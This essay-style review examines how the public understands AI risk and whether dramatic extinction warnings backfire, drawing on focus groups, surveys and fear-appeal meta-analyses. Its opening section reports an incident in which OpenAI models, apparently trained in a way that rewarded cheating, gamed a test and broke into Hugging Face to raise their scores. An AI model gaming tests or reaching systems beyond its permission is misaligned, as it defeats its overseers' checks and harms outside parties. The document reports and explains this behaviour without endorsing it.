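Suppose a woman in one of the August focus groups tells her husband about the hack, and he asks why the models did it. She could give several explanations, and they lead to different expectations about the next incident.

| Her explanation | What she would expect next | What she would want done |
|---|---|---|
| The AI turned on people | Attacks on people it dislikes | Keep AI from becoming hostile |
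| OpenAI was careless | Trouble only at careless companies | Better locks and closer watching |
| Training rewarded high scores, including scores that came from cheating | Shortcuts wherever a shortcut scores well | Better scoring, as well as better locks |

OpenAI's account does not support the first explanation. The models were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face happened to have something they thought would help.

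Some serious commentators blame human error for the incident. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* argues that it was a chain of poor human decisions and that people should stop talking about AI as if it were mythology. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. OpenAI also acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw models using a message board, but the people who dealt with a related problem in July didn't realise what was happening.

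The third explanation is the one that matches the argument about training. Looking back, OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The models also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the tasks the models discussed on their message board were among those 198.

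The second and third explanations can both be true, because better isolation would have contained models that had learned to cheat in training. But someone who knows only the second will expect a more careful company to be safe, and will have no reason to ask what its training rewards.

The August participants may have been closer to the first explanation. After hearing about the hack, they brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films, partly because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Still, a person who associates the hack with *The Terminator* has probably learned that control can fail but misunderstood why.

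Even without an explanation, an incident is a direct counterexample to the belief that AI only does what people tell it to do, and it makes "AI isn't dangerous yet" harder to maintain. But people can fit it into what they already think. Someone who believes in built-in rules can say that OpenAI had switched some of them off for the test, which is close to the truth. Someone who trusts the off switch can point out that OpenAI stopped the tests once it noticed. The hack also doesn't illustrate the hardest step in the argument, because the models were trying to get a better score, which is different from trying to avoid being retrained.

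Adding the cause takes only a few words: "The company scored its AI on passing tests. Cheating scored well, so it learned to cheat, and then it broke into another company to do it." To test whether this helps, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the hack alone, the cause alone, both, or neither. They would then ask everyone to explain a new case, in which a city's AI system was rewarded in training for closing repair requests quickly and now marks broken street lights as fixed when nobody has visited them. If people who read only about the hack answer "it's turning against us" or "they should have tested it better", the incident has worried them without showing them what went wrong.

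## Do dramatic framings backfire?

Warnings that AI could kill everyone generally make people more worried about AI, and no known experiment has clearly shown that they make people believe in the danger less. Hardly anyone has measured whether they leave people feeling helpless. Some campaigners still advise against talking about extinction, and their best evidence is a test in which people found other messages about AI more compelling.

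A message backfires if it moves people away from the belief or action its author wanted to promote, compared with no message. Critics of dramatic warnings often use the word more loosely. Suppose a man watches a video about AI and human extinction. Critics might say it had backfired in any of these cases:

| Result | What he might say afterwards | Is it backfire? |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | "I thought there might be something in this. Now I think they're cranks." | Yes |
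| Distraction | "Who cares about biased hiring software if we're all going to die?" | Yes |
| Fatalism | "If it's that bad, there's no point in doing anything." | Yes |
| A weaker effect | "It worried me a bit, but the video about jobs worried me more." | No |

In the last case the video did some good, and a campaigner who mistook this for backfire might drop a useful message.

### Do people believe the danger less?

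The most direct test of whether dramatic framings backfire was an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a comparison group or to one of three articles about AI. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe because somebody misused them or they got out of control. The first described only the dangers, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

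| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk perception | The fear article raised it most, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk more about AI risk | The fear and hope articles raised it slightly |

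On a seven-point scale, 2% of the comparison group and 9% of those who read the fear article gave the risk the highest rating. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people versus 27, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

An average can hide a minority who react badly, but readers of the fear article were only a third as likely as the comparison group to give the risk the lowest rating. If the article had convinced some of them that the whole subject was nonsense, they should have been more likely to do so.

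Readers did find the fear article less credible than the others. The dissertation's analysis suggests that feeling afraid raised people's estimates of the risk, while doubts about the article lowered them. As with vividness in Tabi Ward's experiment, this explanation is less certain than the comparison between groups. The student wrote all three articles, one for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts may explain part of the results. The survey didn't ask readers to explain how AI might get out of control, so the results don't show what they understood.

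A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, also found that negative articles worked as intended. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits or its risks. Compared with people who read only the definition, those who read about the risks were 0.80 points more negative, on a seven-point scale, about how AI would affect jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life. The article about benefits made people more positive, but by only half as much. Reading about the risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

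This is weaker evidence about extinction, because the article was mostly about errors, surveillance and unfeeling machines. The groups may also have differed in ways other than what they read. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so impatient people stayed in it. That group had 1,330 people, while the other two had 829 and 877. This difference probably can't explain an effect of 0.80 points, but it might explain one of 0.21.

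One possible side effect of the risk article was that its readers became slightly less confident in science (by 0.22 points). This could be awkward for campaigners who rely on scientists to deliver the warning. But the measure of confidence was a question about whether science can overcome almost any problem or creates new problems as it solves old ones. Someone who has just read about the harms of a new technology could reasonably move towards the second answer without trusting scientists any less.

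A single dramatic sentence has much less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues told some people that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who had seen no such sentence. The difference is small but in the intended direction.

Several weaker studies also suggest that dramatic framings don't backfire. The alarming articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues made people more negative about AI, and in Ward's experiment concern rose after every story. Only 6 of the 89 people in the Harvard study by Kestin and Soares lowered their estimate of the risk, although the book under discussion had a very dramatic title. But that study would have missed anyone who stayed away because of the title.

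The conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups heard the catastrophic warnings as fearmongering. This shows that a warning can fail, but Engagious didn't measure whether these participants believed in the danger less than before.

The best-known evidence that dire messages can cause disbelief comes from research on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had 97 students read an article about global warming. Everyone read the same facts, but one version ended with devastating consequences and the other with possible solutions. The devastating version increased scepticism about global warming among students who believed strongly that the world is fair. Feinberg and Willer argue that people who are sure the world is fair have a reason to doubt that innocent children will suffer for their parents' emissions, because that would be unfair.

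The same could be true of AI, since human extinction would be extremely unfair. But Feinberg and Willer found the effect only in people who believed the world is fair, and the groups they compared were small, drawn from 97 students. No known experiment on AI has grouped readers by this belief. If many people reacted to AI warnings this way, the fear article in the Oxford experiment should have produced more of the lowest ratings, but it produced fewer.

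### Do people stop caring about present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" but that serious discussion of actual risks would be.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three experiments at the University of Zurich with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits, except for a comparison group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New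 York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's answers, compared with seeing no headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the last column shows whether each result remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Clear after correction? |
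|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | No |
| How likely immediate harms are (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
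| The same | Third | +0.07 | No |

The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the fall did not reappear. The reported figures imply that the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

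In the first experiment, headlines about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it. This fits Travis M.'s finding that people who worry about one problem with AI tend to worry about the others.

People also already thought AI was much more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. In the third experiment, every group thought immediate harm was more likely, including people who had just read headlines about catastrophe.

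These experiments all measure risk perception, and people can rate every danger highly. But their attention is limited, so a voter who is equally worried about extinction and biased hiring software may write to a politician about only one of them, and the ratings would not show which. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people don't stop worrying about present harms, but weaker evidence that they would still do as much about them.

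Many critics are also more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette companies whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against their product by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves differently, by flooding public debate with possible future risks. If he is right, the harm happens when a parliamentary committee with two hours for AI spends one of them on superintelligence, which an online survey can't detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against the claim that talk of future risks distracts individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects funding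 and regulators' attention.

### What a last place can show

The Seismic Foundation and its partners provided the strongest evidence for talking about something other than existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI were most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

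Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions with four messages in each, so each of the 18 messages came up more than 3,500 times in the survey. Chance probably had little effect on this ranking, unlike the AI Impacts ranking of eleven texts, which rested on about 45 readers per text. The ranking was also consistent across groups of people. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most of them, though it came fourth among those aged 18 to 24.

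The ranking can't show that messages about extinction backfire, because nobody in the survey saw no message. Suppose researchers had measured the percentage of people willing to sign a petition. Either column of these invented results would produce the same order:

| Message | If all the messages help | If the extinction message backfires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Jobs | 42% | 34% |
| Children | 40% | 32% |
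| Extinction | 35% | 27% |

The extinction message persuades 5 people in every 100 in the middle column and puts off 3 in every 100 in the last column. A MaxDiff survey doesn't measure the first row, so it can't distinguish between these situations.

A negative score doesn't show that a message backfired. In this test, a message scored about zero if people picked it as most and least compelling equally often. For each question, people picked one message as most compelling and one as least compelling, so some messages had to score below zero even if people found all 18 persuasive.

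Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message, in which somebody said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. Different extinction messages, perhaps including a real incident, might have done better. The survey also predates the Hugging Face hack and the insiders' warnings of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But Axios also says that Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, which fits the order that Trippenbach and colleagues found.

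Their practical advice doesn't depend on dramatic framings backfiring. Even if every framing helped a little, a campaign that can afford only one advertisement should want the most effective one. They also point out that worry about loss of control has been common for years without creating much political pressure, and that news of teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots led to far more online searches about regulating AI than any extinction warning had.

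Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws people demand because of present harms could also reduce catastrophic risks. After a chatbot contributes to a child's death, for instance, politicians might require companies to test their models before release, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers. All three measures would be useful against loss of control. The researchers admit, however, that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

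This strategy has a drawback that the survey couldn't measure. A message about jobs can persuade people to sign a petition without helping them understand why a company might be unable to correct its own AI, so they may be satisfied with a law that pays for retraining workers. A message that people call compelling also won't necessarily change their minds. According to UC Merced, the forecasts of early job losses that barely increased people's worry did not significantly change their views on government safety nets either. Jobs may have ranked first partly because people were already worried about them.

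### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why existential risk performed poorly. People underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid leap to superintelligence sounds unrealistic to them. They also engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, and they become defensive when reminded of death.

The last reason comes from terror management theory. According to this theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves from it by holding on to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Somebody who hears "everyone dies" would therefore look for a reason to dismiss the speaker. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the title of the book discussed at Harvard could have this effect.

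Many experiments once seemed to support the theory. A review of 277 of them by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) found a moderate average effect. In a typical experiment, students write about their own death or another topic, such as watching television. They then read one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that students who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

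*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of the classic experiments of this kind in 17 laboratories with 1,550 people and did not reproduce the effect, even in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Some supporters of the theory dispute the analysis. But a large, planned replication is less likely to mislead than a collection of smaller studies, because researchers tend to publish the small studies that find an effect.

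The theory has also done badly in research on frightening messages themselves. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples from earlier studies, with more than 27,000 people in all. In 89 of the studies, the message mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions:

- Mentioning death should help when a message recommends something that boosts self-esteem, such as dieting to look better.
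- It should do harm when a message asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem.
- It should work better when researchers measure the result after a delay.

None of the three predictions held. But most of these messages were about health, and a warning that smoking kills is different from a warning that everyone will die, so the theory might still apply to warnings about extinction.

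Even then, the theory wouldn't clearly predict that people reject warnings about AI. If a reminder of death makes people cling to what they already believe, someone who thinks technology always turns out well may dismiss the warning, but someone who has long distrusted technology companies may embrace it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI. In the Oxford experiment, the article most likely to remind people of death raised their perception of the risk the most.

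### Do frightened people give up?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by stressing a threat. The most influential explanation of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises in a study of students. According to this model, people who feel threatened judge whether they can do anything about it. There are two parts to this judgement:

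- Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works. ("The vaccine prevents tetanus.")
- Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. ("I can get to the clinic on Thursday.")

People who feel threatened and believe they can protect themselves try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who feel threatened but see no way to protect themselves try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, play it down or decide that the message was exaggerated.

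AI seems a bad case for a fear appeal because people can't protect themselves from loss of control the way they can get vaccinated against a disease. The usual recommendation is a law or a treaty, which a single reader can't bring about. If the model is right, frightening someone who already feels as helpless as Theusch, the truck driver, could make him avoid the subject.

Researchers have argued for decades about how often fear appeals backfire. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents say that they trigger defensive reactions and rarely work, while supporters say that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals moved people an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, and found no circumstances in which they backfired. Messages with no reassurance about the recommended action had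 a weaker effect, but not a harmful one. In studies that compared the two, very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what the messages said. They combined 158 comparisons between a fear appeal and a milder message or none, with almost 20,000 people in total. The outcome was what people intended to do or did. The last column gives the percentage of the time that a randomly picked person who saw the fear appeal would be closer to following the advice than a randomly picked person who didn't. As in the earlier table on climate messages, 50 would mean no effect.

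| Type of fear appeal | Effect (standard deviations) | Times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 59 |
| States that the recommended action works | 0.35 | 60 |
| Doesn't mention whether it works | 0.18 | 55 |
| Casts doubt on whether it works | 0.23 | 56 |
| Calls the action difficult | 0.09 | 53 |
| About the environment or society | 0.06 | 52 |

Telling people that the action works made a clear difference, as the model predicts, but telling them that they were capable of it did not, which the model doesn't predict. The fourth row fits the model even less well. Messages that frightened people and then cast doubt on the remedy should have been the most likely to backfire, according to the model, yet on average they still moved people in the intended direction. Messages describing the action as difficult had an effect so small that it may have been zero.

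The last row probably matters most for AI. About 80% of the messages were about health, where the danger is personal and the remedy is often a medical appointment. A warning about loss of control is more like the fear appeals about the environment or society, which barely changed what people intended to do. This suggests that frightening warnings about AI would have little effect on people's intentions, rather than backfire.

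Sceptics have good reason to distrust averages like these, because many studies record only what people say they will do. *Threatening communication*, a meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then recorded behaviour, and six qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high and had no effect when it was low. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal in that study made no difference.

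The two sides disagree mainly about whether frightening people without offering a remedy helps a little or not at all. Neither result is a backfire, though the difference may matter to people choosing between messages.

In the largest climate test, the effect of a dramatic framing depended on what researchers measured. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was to frighten or sadden people with bleak information about climate change. This increased willingness to share information on social media by about 12 percentage points, more than any other approach did. But other approaches did more to increase belief in climate change and support for policy.

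Participants could also get real trees planted by working through a dull task on a screen. Several of the approaches, including the bleak one, led people to plant fewer trees than the comparison group. This counts as backfire for the bleak message, but fatalism may not be the cause, because some approaches that were not frightening had the same effect. Perhaps people who had already spent several minutes on a climate exercise had less patience for the task or felt they had done enough.

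The Oxford experiment offers some evidence that warnings about AI do not cause fatalism. Readers of its fear article, which described no solutions, became more supportive of regulation and of a pause, and slightly more inclined to read and talk about the subject. People who had given up would presumably see little point in any of that. But these were survey answers, and agreeing that the government should act takes far less effort than writing to a politician about it.

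Support for an AI regulator seemed to depend even more on whether people believed regulation works than on fear. The hope article did at least as well as the fear article on this measure, apparently because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This fits the results on response efficacy. A message about AI could describe the danger, then propose a specific measure and give a reason to think it would help, such as "Aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, and governments could give a regulator the same power over AI."

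Readers who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause, perhaps because they thought somebody already had the problem under control. Campaigners who want a regulator might therefore choose a different article from campaigners who want development to stop.

No known experiment on AI warnings has included a direct question about whether people think anything can be done. The question would need careful wording, because some people who sound fatalistic understand the argument well. Someone may conclude that nobody could control a superintelligent system and still think that governments can stop companies from building one. If the only question were "Can humans control advanced AI?", that person would seem to have given up. Researchers should also ask "Could anything people do now prevent a disaster?" and, if the answer is yes, what that would be.
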